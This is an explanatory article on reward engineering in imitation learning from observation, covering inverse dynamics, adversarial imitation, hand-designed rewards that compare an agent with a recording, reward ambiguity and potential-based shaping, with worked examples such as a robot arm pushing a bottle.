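# Reward Engineering in Imitation from Observation

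## Learning a task from recordings that lack actions

Imitation from observation means training an agent to perform a task from recordings that show what a demonstrator's body and surroundings did, but not the actions that caused it. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated character or a program that plays a game, and the recording may be a film or a table of joint positions from motion capture. Roboticists were already working on the problem in the early 2000s, and Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, credit deep learning and better image recognition for the later wave of methods. In one family of these methods, reward engineering, a person designs a formula that scores the agent against the recording, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase its score.

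### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical score. For example, a robot arm might have to push a bottle across a table to a painted mark. Many times a second, the arm's controller receives a description of the situation and sends a command to the motors. The complete description is the *state*, written s, which here consists of the arm's joint angles and velocities and the bottle's position and speed. The command is the *action*, written a, which here is a set of motor torques. A single camera image of the table is only an *observation*, because it omits part of the state, such as the bottle's speed. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field, makes the same distinction and warns that s is often used for both states and observations.

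The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. It can fall between 0 and 1 because the same push may slide the bottle two centimetres on one attempt and tip it over on the next. Together, these probabilities are the environment's *dynamics*. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. One complete attempt under a policy is a *rollout*.

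After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number r. For the bottle it might be 1 on the step when the bottle reaches the mark, which also ends the rollout, and 0 on every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, usually with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a rollout that receives its reward of 1 at step 5 has a return of 0.59, and one that receives it at step 20 has a return of 0.12. Without discounting, both returns are 1. Discounting therefore favours faster rollouts here, even though the reward has no term for speed.

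Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. A common method is to run the current policy, record the rollouts, adjust the network to make actions followed by higher returns more probable, and repeat. The rewards are the only information about the task that this procedure needs. If the arm receives a reward of 1 when the bottle is on the mark, training favours any behaviour that puts it there, whereas a reward of 1 for every contact with the bottle would favour tapping it.

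### What the recordings leave out

Rewards for real tasks are often hard to write, so imitation learning uses demonstrations instead. Each demonstration is usually a list of state-action pairs. For example, a person might guide a robot's arm through pushing an object while the robot logs its joint angles as states and the torques as actions.

The simplest use of such a log is *behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs and needs no trial and error. A well-known weakness, described in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023), is that a small mistake takes the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, and the training data don't show how to get back.

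Behavioural cloning minimises a loss that depends on the demonstrator's action at every step, so it can't be applied directly to recordings that lack actions. A film of a person pushing a bottle, for example, supplies thousands of inputs but no action labels. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward (or its negative, a cost) from demonstrations and then trains on it, has the same problem in its standard form. As Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, it requires computing the demonstrator's average cost over state-action pairs, which is impossible from states alone.

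Motion capture measures bodies closely but does not record actions. It typically tracks markers on a performer and yields a sequence of poses. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters from such clips and represents each clip as a series of target poses. The character's own actions are commands to joint controllers that produce torques, and the clip does not include those commands. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) describes such control signals as typically inaccessible in real-world capture, and according to *PhysReaction* (2024), recovering precise actions takes high-precision force sensors or advanced tracking. *PhysReaction* instead had an existing controller imitate the clips ten times in simulation and kept the good runs. The overall success rate was about 50%.

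Online video contains even less information, since it also lacks joint angles. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) states that human videos are not "action data" for robots. Even if better sensors recorded the demonstrator's actions, those actions would be muscle commands, which a robot arm can't execute because it has no muscles.

### Recovering the missing actions

One approach is to infer the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and estimates the action that led from one to the other, P(a | s, s′). *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) trains this model on the learner's own experience. The learner first acts at random and records the states before and after each action. A network learns to predict the action from those two states, then labels every step of the demonstration with its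 best guess. Behavioural cloning then treats these labels as the real actions. For the bottle, the arm would move at random until the network could tell which torques produce which movements, and would need the recording only after that.

The random phase took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for a simulated walker with 111 state variables. But the competing methods needed at least 40 times as many interactions with the environment to reach the same performance, even though they had the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrators in these tests were trained agents with the same body as the learner, which is the easiest case. In later experiments by the same team, the method did poorly on simulated hopping and walking, perhaps because early errors built up, as they can in cloning.

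*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) applied the idea to Minecraft at much larger scale. Paid players supplied a small labelled set, and a model trained on it labelled videos from the web. Minecraft suits the approach because the player and the agent use the same controls, unlike a person and a robot arm. Even so, work on robots continues to build on the approach, as in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026).

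A *forward dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Because the recordings lack actions, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) substitutes "latent actions", which are labels for the kinds of change that occur. A network learns these labels from the recordings alone, together with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and a label. A limited number of trials in the environment then connects the labels to real actions, so that label 3, for example, might correspond to "push left". Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues object in *Learning from Observation* (2025) that this method assumes a discrete set of latent actions, which may fit poorly where actions are continuous, as torques are. Latent actions have nonetheless become a standard way to use human video in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers several such systems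 and treats their labels as pseudo-labels that still need grounding in real robot actions.

### Letting a classifier supply the reward

Adversarial imitation can work without actions by comparing the learner's behaviour directly with the demonstrator's. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the learner earns reward when its data is classified as the demonstrator's. The original version, generative adversarial imitation learning, gave the classifier state-action pairs. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) removed the actions and used features of single states, while Torabi and colleagues used pairs of successive states. Training cycles through running the policy, updating the classifier on the new rollouts, and updating the policy with the classifier's output as reward.

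The reason this works takes one line of algebra, which Burnwal and colleagues set out for state-action pairs and which carries over to pairs of states. Let μᴱ and μᴸ measure how often the demonstrator and the learner make a given transition, with discounting. A perfectly trained classifier assigns the demonstrator the probability c = μᴱ / (μᴱ + μᴸ). Then

log c − log(1 − c) = log(μᴱ / μᴸ).

This reward is positive for transitions that the learner makes less often than the demonstrator and negative for those it makes more often, so maximising it makes the learner's behaviour more like the demonstrator's. The reward uses pairs of states because different behaviours can produce the same single states. For example, two agents that circle a ring in opposite directions visit the same positions equally often, so a classifier that receives only positions cannot tell them apart.

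Merel and colleagues found no benefit from giving the classifier actions when they trained a simulated two-legged walker. Their explanation is that when every joint has a motor and the environment is deterministic, two successive states already determine the action between them. Torabi and colleagues similarly came close to the performance of the original method, which uses actions, on several simulated control tasks. When learning from images, their agent fell short of the demonstrator but matched an agent trained on images with access to the task's reward, which suggests that the use of images limited its performance. A practical drawback is that adversarial methods need so many rollouts that, as of the 2019 survey, researchers had mostly confined them to fairly simple simulations.

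The classifier still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as similar by choosing its features. When Merel and colleagues gave it every feature that the policy used, their simulated humanoid moved its arms jerkily. Its movement improved greatly after they changed the features, giving the classifier only body-centred motion readings and the vectors from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head.

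### Designing the reward from the recording

The remaining route makes that decision explicit. For the bottle, a designer could extract the bottle's position from each frame of the recording and set

r_t = −‖b_t − b̂_t‖,

where b_t is the bottle's position at step t of the learner's rollout and b̂_t its position at step t of the demonstration. The reward is 0 when the two agree and falls as they separate. Reinforcement learning then finds the torques, and the demonstrator's torques never enter the formula.

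Such a formula can stay fixed throughout training, whereas the classifier's reward changes with every update. A person can also read the formula and predict some of what it will encourage, but it only estimates what the task rewards. Burnwal and colleagues judge that methods of this kind are easy to formalise and that their performance depends on the designer's choice. Torabi, Warnell and Stone also raised the time these methods take when arguing for behavioural cloning from observation. The reward does not exist until the demonstration arrives, so the learner must do its trial and error afterwards and repeat it for each new task.

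The 2019 survey classes both adversarial methods and reward engineering as *model-free*. OpenAI's *Part 2* defines a model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. A model-free arm learns which pushes earn reward without learning to predict where the bottle will go. A model-free method may still train other networks, such as a classifier or one that turns images into features, because the label refers only to the environment's dynamics. It usually needs more trials than a method that can plan with a good model. But a learned model contains errors, and a policy can exploit them, so it may perform badly on the real table even when the model predicts that it will do well.

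Burnwal and colleagues found that recent algorithms often fit the 2019 scheme badly and proposed their own. Their scheme adds methods in which one policy selects a goal state, either taken from the demonstration or modelled on it, and another determines how to reach it.

### Differences of body, viewpoint and pace

The bottle formula assumes that a step of the demonstration and a step of the rollout are comparable. Often they are not.

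The demonstrator and the learner may have different bodies. A person and a robot arm do not share a set of joints, and even two robots of the same make can respond differently to the same command because of a worn part, a low battery or a heavier load. The lack of actions is partly an advantage here, since copying the demonstrator's actions on a different body may produce a different effect. But states do not always transfer either. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, notes that a human actor's transitions may be physically impossible for the learner. Whether states transfer depends largely on which part of the state the comparison uses. Merel and colleagues trained a three-link arm to imitate a two-link arm by giving the classifier only the vector from the arm's tip to its target, which means nearly the same thing on both bodies. The bottle's position is likewise easier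 to compare across bodies than the angles of the demonstrator's elbow.

The viewpoints may differ too. If someone filmed the demonstration from across the table and the robot's camera hangs overhead, the same arrangement of arm and bottle produces two different images, and subtracting one from the other mostly measures the difference in camera position. Recording from the learner's viewpoint avoids this problem but is often impractical or impossible.

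The formula also penalises differences in pace. Suppose the demonstrator slides the bottle 40 centimetres in 40 steps, and the arm moves it along the same path at half the speed. At step 40 the arm's bottle has covered 20 centimetres, so the formula penalises it for a 20-centimetre error even though it has not left the path. Torabi and colleagues count this *temporal misalignment* as a drawback of rewards that measure distance step by step, because such rewards require every demonstration to reach the same point of the task at the same time. Some researchers deal with the problem before training starts. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), which trains robots on a mixture of robot demonstrations and human video, matched the video to the robot's pace by having people work at that pace or by adjusting the speed of the footage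 afterwards.

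## What counts as reward engineering

The bottle formula fits the definition of reward engineering in the 2019 survey by Torabi and colleagues, under which a person designs the reward function from the demonstrations. They add that this reward need not be the one that produced the demonstrator's behaviour, and they describe designed rewards as "simply estimates inferred from the demonstration data". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) repeats the definition. So does Torabi's 2021 dissertation, *Imitation Learning from Observation*, which calls the method "cost engineering" because it uses costs instead of rewards.

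In their 2025 survey, Burnwal and colleagues instead emphasize that the reward is a "fixed function" of the demonstrations, which takes the learner's state or transition and returns a measure of how close it is to the demonstrated behaviour. The two descriptions cover mostly the same methods. Most of the disputed cases involve a reward that a person designed but that changes during training, or one that a network learned but that stays fixed.

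### Five design choices

A typical engineered reward compares the rollout with the recorded demonstration. Its designer decides what to measure, which part of the demonstration to use as the reference, how to pair moments of the rollout with moments of the reference, which distance to use, and how to turn that distance into a reward. The designer can measure, for example, an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or state.

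| Choice | In the bottle formula | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Position of the bottle | Joint angles, matching points in two images, an embedding |
| Reference | Every frame of the recording | A few checkpoints, an average of several demonstrations, a prediction of the demonstrator's next state |
| Pairing | Same step number | Next checkpoint in order, best match over the whole rollout |
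| Distance | Euclidean | Squared Euclidean, dot product, share of image points that match |
| Conversion to reward | Minus sign | Decaying exponential, bonus for coming close enough |

According to Zhang and colleagues, most methods in this class use the negative Euclidean distance between the states of the learner and the demonstrator, or between embeddings of those states. Designers have therefore differed mainly in how they measure the distance, what reference they measure it from, and how they pair the learner's states with the reference. Kimura and colleagues (2018), for example, train a network to predict the demonstrator's next state and use its prediction as the reference. This avoids pairing states by step number, because the network predicts from the learner's current state.

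Changing a single choice can change which behaviour scores well. Suppose the bottle formula used the nearest point in the recording instead of the point with the same step number. The arm that moved the bottle along the right path at half speed would no longer be penalized for being slow. But an arm that never touched the bottle would also score perfectly, since the bottle's starting position is in the recording. Averaging demonstrations to make the reference can also cause problems. If two demonstrators push the bottle around opposite sides of an obstacle, the average of their paths may run straight through the obstacle.

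Some methods merge several choices into one component. Goo and Niekum (2019) train a network to predict whether two frames are in the right order and use its output, between 0 and 1, as a measure of progress. The designer chooses how to train the network but does not define a distance.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial imitation and task rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning also produces a reward from demonstrations, but it does so by searching for one under which the demonstrator is optimal or nearly so. Torabi and colleagues write this search in a form that needs no actions, as part of their work on adversarial imitation. It looks for the cost c(s, s′) that maximises

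min_π E_π[c(s, s′)] − E_E[c(s, s′)] − ψ(c).

Here E_π is the average under a policy π, E_E is the average under the demonstrator, and ψ is a penalty that favours some cost functions over others. The minimum is the lowest average cost any policy can achieve, so the first two terms together cannot exceed zero. They equal zero when no policy has a lower average cost than the demonstrator.

Many cost functions pass this test, including a useless one that is zero everywhere. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Later methods add conditions to choose among them. The search also takes a lot of computation. In the usual procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the learner runs its policy, estimates a reward from its own data and the demonstrator's, solves a complete reinforcement learning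 problem with that reward, and starts again.

Reward engineering does not search for rewards that make the demonstration optimal. The demonstration happens to be optimal under the bottle formula, because it earns 0 at every step, the most any behaviour can earn. Without discounting, it is also optimal under a reward of 1 for reaching the painted mark. The designer of the bottle formula chose it without comparing the two rewards, and the difference matters if someone moves the mark. A reward for reaching the mark would still describe the task, but the bottle formula would reward moving the bottle to the old position.

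Adversarial imitation, unlike a fixed formula, scores the same behaviour differently as the learner changes. Suppose a certain push makes up 10% of the demonstrator's transitions and 1% of the learner's. With a perfect classifier, the log-ratio reward from the previous section is log 10, or about 2.3. If the push later makes up 20% of the learner's transitions, its reward falls to about −0.7. Once the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, the reward is 0 for every transition and contains no information about the task.

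A person can also write a task reward without a demonstration, such as the reward of 1 for reaching the mark. Outside imitation learning, "reward engineering" often includes this kind of work too. Swapping the recording for a different one and scoring the same rollout again distinguishes the two, because only the bottle formula's scores change. Many rewards mix the two, for example by adding a bonus for keeping the bottle upright. They still count as reward engineering here because part of the score depends on the recording.

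### When a network supplies part of the reward

A reward can count as engineered even if part of it is learned. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn video frames into embeddings of 32 numbers, using footage of the same events from several viewpoints. For a pouring task, they used about an hour of video, divided equally among people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms. The reference was a single video of a person pouring. The team paired its frames with the robot's by step number, wrote a formula for the reward, and chose the formula's weights by experiment.

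People therefore made all five choices, even though a network supplied the measurement. Both surveys count the method as reward engineering. Success still depended on the network as well as the hand-designed formula. When Sermanet and colleagues kept the pouring set-up but used embeddings from other networks, the robot failed to learn the task.

In *IL-flOw* (2022), a network also supplies the reference. The method fits a probability model to the demonstrator's observation sequences and uses it to produce rewards, so the learner has no particular frame to match. Reward learning is separate from policy training, and the paper describes the resulting signal as "non-adversarial, stationary and reusable". The method is close to that of Kimura and colleagues, but uses a probability instead of a distance. It seems to qualify as reward engineering, though only barely.

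Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, go further and learn the reward itself. Their method, T-REX, starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each state, and adding these up gives a predicted return R̂ for each demonstration. The model's probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

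exp(R̂_j) / (exp(R̂_i) + exp(R̂_j)).

If the predicted returns are 3 for j and 1 for i, the probability that j ranks above i is 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over pairs in which j has the higher rank. The network trains on short segments, which were 50 steps long in the tests with simulated robots. This training finishes before reinforcement learning begins and requires no interaction with the environment.

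T-REX produces a fixed reward function, and Burnwal and colleagues list it under reward engineering, although nobody designed a comparison between the agent's states and a demonstration. Once training ends, the network outputs a reward for each state without pairing it with a reference frame or measuring a distance between them. People supply the ranking of the demonstrations and, in the simulated-robot tests, a standard penalty on joint torques, which Brown and colleagues added to the learned reward. That penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

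Brown and colleagues call T-REX inverse reinforcement learning. *TROFI* (2025), which uses the same loss and then labels a stored dataset with the learned reward, keeps that name. The name is not a perfect fit, because inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator near-optimal, whereas T-REX looks for one that explains the ranking, even if every demonstration is poor. The learner can then do better than the best demonstration. The ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, since that reward cannot place one demonstration above another. Under the 2019 definition, T-REX is better described as reward learning than as reward engineering.

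### What "fixed" has to mean

Burnwal and colleagues also include a reward that changes during training. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues, 2021) trains one model to predict the demonstrator's next observation and another to predict the learner's. The reward for a step is the log-probability of the next observation under the demonstrator's model minus its log-probability under the learner's. The demonstrator's model is fully trained before the learner starts, but the learner's model keeps training alongside the policy, so the reward for a movement falls as it becomes more typical of the learner.

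This reward looks much like the log ratio in adversarial imitation. Jaegle and colleagues reject the adversarial label because their method minimises a measure of the difference between two distributions and does not train a classifier against the policy. They derive the reward from inverse reinforcement learning. Their point about the training procedure is fair, but the reward still changes with the learner, so the method falls outside the 2025 survey's description of reward engineering.

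Other rewards stay fixed but need more than the current state or transition as input. Even the bottle formula needs the step number, because the same bottle position can be on schedule at one step and behind schedule at a later one.

Some methods use the whole history. Sonwa and colleagues encode the rollout up to the current step and measure its distance from an encoding of the demonstration. Another reward in the 2025 survey uses *optimal transport*, which matches the steps of the rollout to those of the demonstration so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The arm's behavior at step 30 can change this matching and therefore the reward for step 10.

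Rewards computed from whole trajectories can count as reward engineering if "fixed" applies to the scoring rule and not to individual states. A fixed rule gives the same rewards for the same rollout and recording throughout training. Neither the classifier's reward in adversarial imitation nor the reward of Jaegle and colleagues meets this condition.

### The model-free label and the 2025 classes

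The 2019 survey classifies reward engineering as model-free, which only partly describes time-contrastive networks. Sermanet and colleagues trained their robot with PILQR, an algorithm that fits a simple linear model of the dynamics at each time step, uses it to improve the robot's commands, and then makes model-free corrections. They also added the embedding to the robot's state and reported that this let the linear model speed up training significantly. The robot learned to pour in ten rounds of ten rollouts, and PILQR accounts for some of that speed.

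The label makes sense if it describes only the reward, because the formula doesn't require a dynamics model and a model-free algorithm could maximise the same score. Torabi's own adversarial method, DEALIO, also learns a forward dynamics model, but his dissertation classifies it as model-based. One possible reason is that DEALIO uses its model to learn the cost as well as the policy, whereas PILQR's model isn't used to compute the reward.

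Burnwal and colleagues could not fit some recent work into the 2019 classes. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* is one example, which they describe as using both forward and inverse dynamics models. Another method combines an inverse dynamics model with adversarial training. The DICE family of methods is even harder to place. These methods estimate how often a good imitator would visit each state or transition, then train a policy to fit that estimate. Several do so entirely from stored data.

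The 2025 survey sorts methods by how they train the policy. Its classes are supervised learning, goals taken from the demonstration, reward engineering, and distribution matching, which includes both adversarial imitation and DICE. Whether a method learns a dynamics model no longer determines its class. The reward engineering class contains four of the seven methods that the 2019 survey listed under reward engineering, including time-contrastive networks.

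The new classes also overlap. Lee and colleagues (2019) reward the learner for reaching a later state selected from the demonstration, and Burnwal and colleagues place this method under goals. Torabi classes a similar method as cost engineering. It selects a subgoal from the demonstration every few steps and uses the Euclidean distance to that subgoal as the cost.

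## Three rewards that can differ

The surveys call an engineered reward an estimate but don't fully specify what it estimates. It could be either the *true task reward* or the *demonstrator's reward*. The true task reward scores behaviour as the people who want the task done would score it, and usually nobody has written it down. The demonstrator's reward is the one that the demonstrator's behaviour maximises, exactly or roughly. Any two of these three rewards can differ.

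Suppose the person in the bottle recording has a sore shoulder and pushes the bottle along a curve to spare it. The people who want the bottle on the mark don't care about the shoulder, so the curve is optimal under the demonstrator's reward but wastes time under the true one. The demonstrator's reward and the engineered reward differ when something unexpected happens. If someone knocks the table and the bottle slides sideways, the demonstrator would push it to the mark from its new position, but the bottle formula gives more reward for going back to the recorded path. The engineered reward can also differ from the true one, as in Burnwal and colleagues' example of a robot that has to put a pen in a box. If most of the reward comes late in the task, the robot can collect some of it by moving near the box without the pen.

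An engineered reward can also be closer to the true reward than the demonstrator's reward is. If a designer scores only the last frame of the bottle recording, the reward doesn't depend on the curve in the movement, which came from the demonstrator's sore shoulder. A method that recovered the demonstrator's reward perfectly could still give the learner the wrong goal, because that reward includes sparing the shoulder.

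This problem often doesn't show up in simulated tests, because the demonstrator is a trained agent that doesn't need to protect its shoulder. For example, *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues, 2018) used 2,000 rollouts of a trained agent as demonstrations for a simulated two-joint arm.

### Many rewards fit the same recording

Suppose the bottle can move at most one centimetre per step, and the demonstrator pushes it straight to a mark 40 centimetres away at full speed. This is optimal under a discounted reward of 1 for arriving, a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival, or a penalty equal to the remaining distance. An observer can't tell from the recording which of these the demonstrator had in mind. If a wall now blocks the last ten centimetres, the distance penalty still favours pushing the bottle up to the wall. The other two rewards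 give every behaviour the same score, because the bottle can't reach the mark.

Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and proposed preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists two causes besides constant rewards, such as the one that is zero everywhere. The first is that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. The second is that the demonstrator may never meet a situation in which two candidate rewards differ. Recording the same push more times does not remove any of these causes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

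Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. An optimal demonstrator's trajectories barely constrain the rewards in states it never visits. The main constraint is that going there must not be worth more than staying on the demonstrated course. These trajectories leave the reward more ambiguous than almost every other source of data the researchers studied, including comparisons in which a person picks the better of two rollouts with some random error.

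A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who makes none. If mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way, the frequency of each mistake shows roughly how much reward it loses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that such a demonstrator's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. The next part of this section explains why potentials are hard to detect.

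These results assume that the data include actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so removing the actions can't reduce the ambiguity and can easily increase it. For example, an arm might make the same movement with its joints relaxed or with two motors pushing against each other. The positions and speeds would be the same, so a recording without actions couldn't show whether the demonstrator's reward penalized effort.

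Extra data or assumptions can narrow the choice of reward. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be identified up to a constant if the same demonstrator acts under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided its choices are random in a particular way. *f-IRL* (2020) reaches a similar result by assuming that the true reward depends on states alone. Neither result helps much when a designer has only one video of one task. Recent work, including *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), keeps the whole set of possible rewards and looks for a sensible representative of it.

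### Differences that do no harm

Two different rewards can lead the learner to behave the same way. If every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true one, a designer who only needs an optimal policy can pick any of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) similarly notes that, for imitation, the inferred preferences don't have to be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner imitate.

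The best-known harmless difference comes from *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. But shaping can go badly wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back for ever, gaining 1 point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

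The cure is to take the bonus back when the learner retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a potential Φ(s) to every state and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra term is also optimal without it, and the reverse. They also show that nothing outside this form is safe in general. For any other shaping term there is some combination of task reward and dynamics in which it changes the optimal policy.

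The reason is that the terms cancel. Over a rollout of n steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If rollouts never end, Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of all policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the environment's dynamics are.

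Without the task reward, the shaping term alone gives every policy −Φ(s₀) on average, so it favours no policy over any other. This matters in imitation because a natural design is to reward the learner at each step for getting closer to the demonstration. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. Such a term can speed up learning when added to a task reward, but it can't replace one.

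Rollouts of finite length complicate this, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish. Let Φ be minus the bottle's distance from the mark in centimetres, with no discounting and a start 40 centimetres away. A rollout that ends on the mark receives 40 and one that ends ten centimetres short receives 30, so the shaping term now favours finishing on the mark. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends, which gives both rollouts 40. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) objects that this removes useful guidance, because all rollouts that miss the goal then get the same return. A progress reward of this form can teach a learner something on its own only through the final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ).

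The bottle formula is a distance rather than a change in distance, so its terms don't cancel. It favours some policies over others, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. A designer could turn it into a shaping term by using Φ = −‖b_t − b̂_t‖ as the potential and including the step number in the state. Adding that term to a task reward would be safe, but most imitation problems have no task reward. The classical guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it doesn't cover a potential computed by a network that is still learning.

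Whether other differences between rewards are harmless depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works on a real table. If the reward for a step can depend on the state it leads to, rewards that fit the training data equally well can assign any value to an action wherever the two sets of dynamics differ. A reward that was good enough in the simulator may therefore not be good enough on the real table.

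### The argument from similarity to success

Designers seldom spell out why a learner that resembles the demonstrator should succeed at the task. Kimura and colleagues do. They hypothesise that making the learner's states resemble the demonstrator's will raise its future reward, because the demonstrator already chooses actions that maximise its own. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

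1. The demonstrator is competent at the task.
2. The measured features include what the task needs.
3. Pace doesn't matter, or the comparison allows for it.
4. The learner can reach the demonstrated states.
5. When one rollout is more similar to the demonstration than another, it is also better by the true task reward.

There is a sound core to this. Suppose the true reward at each step depends only on the measured features, and that moving those features by one unit changes it by at most L. If the learner is at distance d_t from the demonstration at step t, then without discounting

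|true return of learner − true return of demonstrator| ≤ L(d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …).

When all the distances are zero, the learner does exactly as well as the demonstrator, even if the true reward is unknown. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on an assumption of this sort when they treat the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. L is then the length of the weight vector.

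The inequality is much less useful when the learner is close but not exact. If the true reward is 1 on the mark and 0 a millimetre away, L is very large, so a small distance does not guarantee a high reward.

**Competence.** The demonstrator has to perform well by the standard of the true reward. If a person spills some water while pouring, a reward based on distance from the demonstration will reward the learner for spilling too. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it needs a model of how behaviour relates to the demonstrator's reward. Skalse and Abate argue that such models will always be somewhat wrong for people. Most assume that the demonstrator discounts the future at a constant rate and is indifferent to risk, but human behaviour departs from both assumptions.

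A distance formula avoids modelling the demonstrator but still defines success as matching the demonstration. T-REX relaxes this standard by using a ranking of demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to recover the set of true rewards from several suboptimal demonstrators.

**Features.** If a recording leaves out a feature that matters to the task, a learner can match the recording and still fail. For example, a robot moves along a line, and the recording contains only its position: 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4. The task is to press a switch, which the demonstrator did while at position 2, but the recording doesn't include the switch. One learner copies the positions and never presses the switch. Another starts a step late but does press it.

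| | Position at each step | Total distance | Switch pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | – | Yes |
| Copying learner | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | No |
| Late learner | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Yes |

When the reward is the negative of the distance, the copying learner gets a return of 0, the highest possible, but fails, while the late learner gets −4 and succeeds. The switch appears in the recording only as a pause at position 2, which the copying learner reproduces.

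A learner that copied the positions and also pressed the switch would earn 0 as well, so the formula scores success and failure equally. A small extra term can then tip the reward toward failure. Kimura and colleagues, for instance, added a penalty on the size of the actions so that their simulated arm would take the shortest path. If pressing the switch takes effort, a penalty like that gives the failing copy a higher reward than the successful one.

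Adding the switch to the measurements helps, but only with a suitable weight. Suppose its reading changes from 0 to 1 on the second step at position 2 and stays there, and each step with the wrong reading adds w to the distance. The copying learner has the wrong reading on four steps, so its total is 4w. The late learner has it on one step, so its total is 4 + w. With w = 1, the copying learner still has the lower total, 4 against 5. The late learner's total is lower only when w exceeds 4/3. The demonstration doesn't specify w, so the designer has to know how much a pressed switch matters compared with being in the right place on time.

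The late learner's distance comes entirely from its slower pace at the start. If the comparison lets one moment of the demonstration match several moments of the rollout, that distance falls to 0. This change alone only ties the late learner with the copying learner. Adding the switch reading puts them in the right order for any positive w, because the copying learner never produces the later states in which the switch is on.

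Flexible matching isn't always better. If the switch opened a gate for only two steps, a learner that waited too long after pressing it would find the gate closed, and a comparison that ignored pace would not detect the delay. Whether pace matters depends on the task, and one recording at one speed can't show whether it does.

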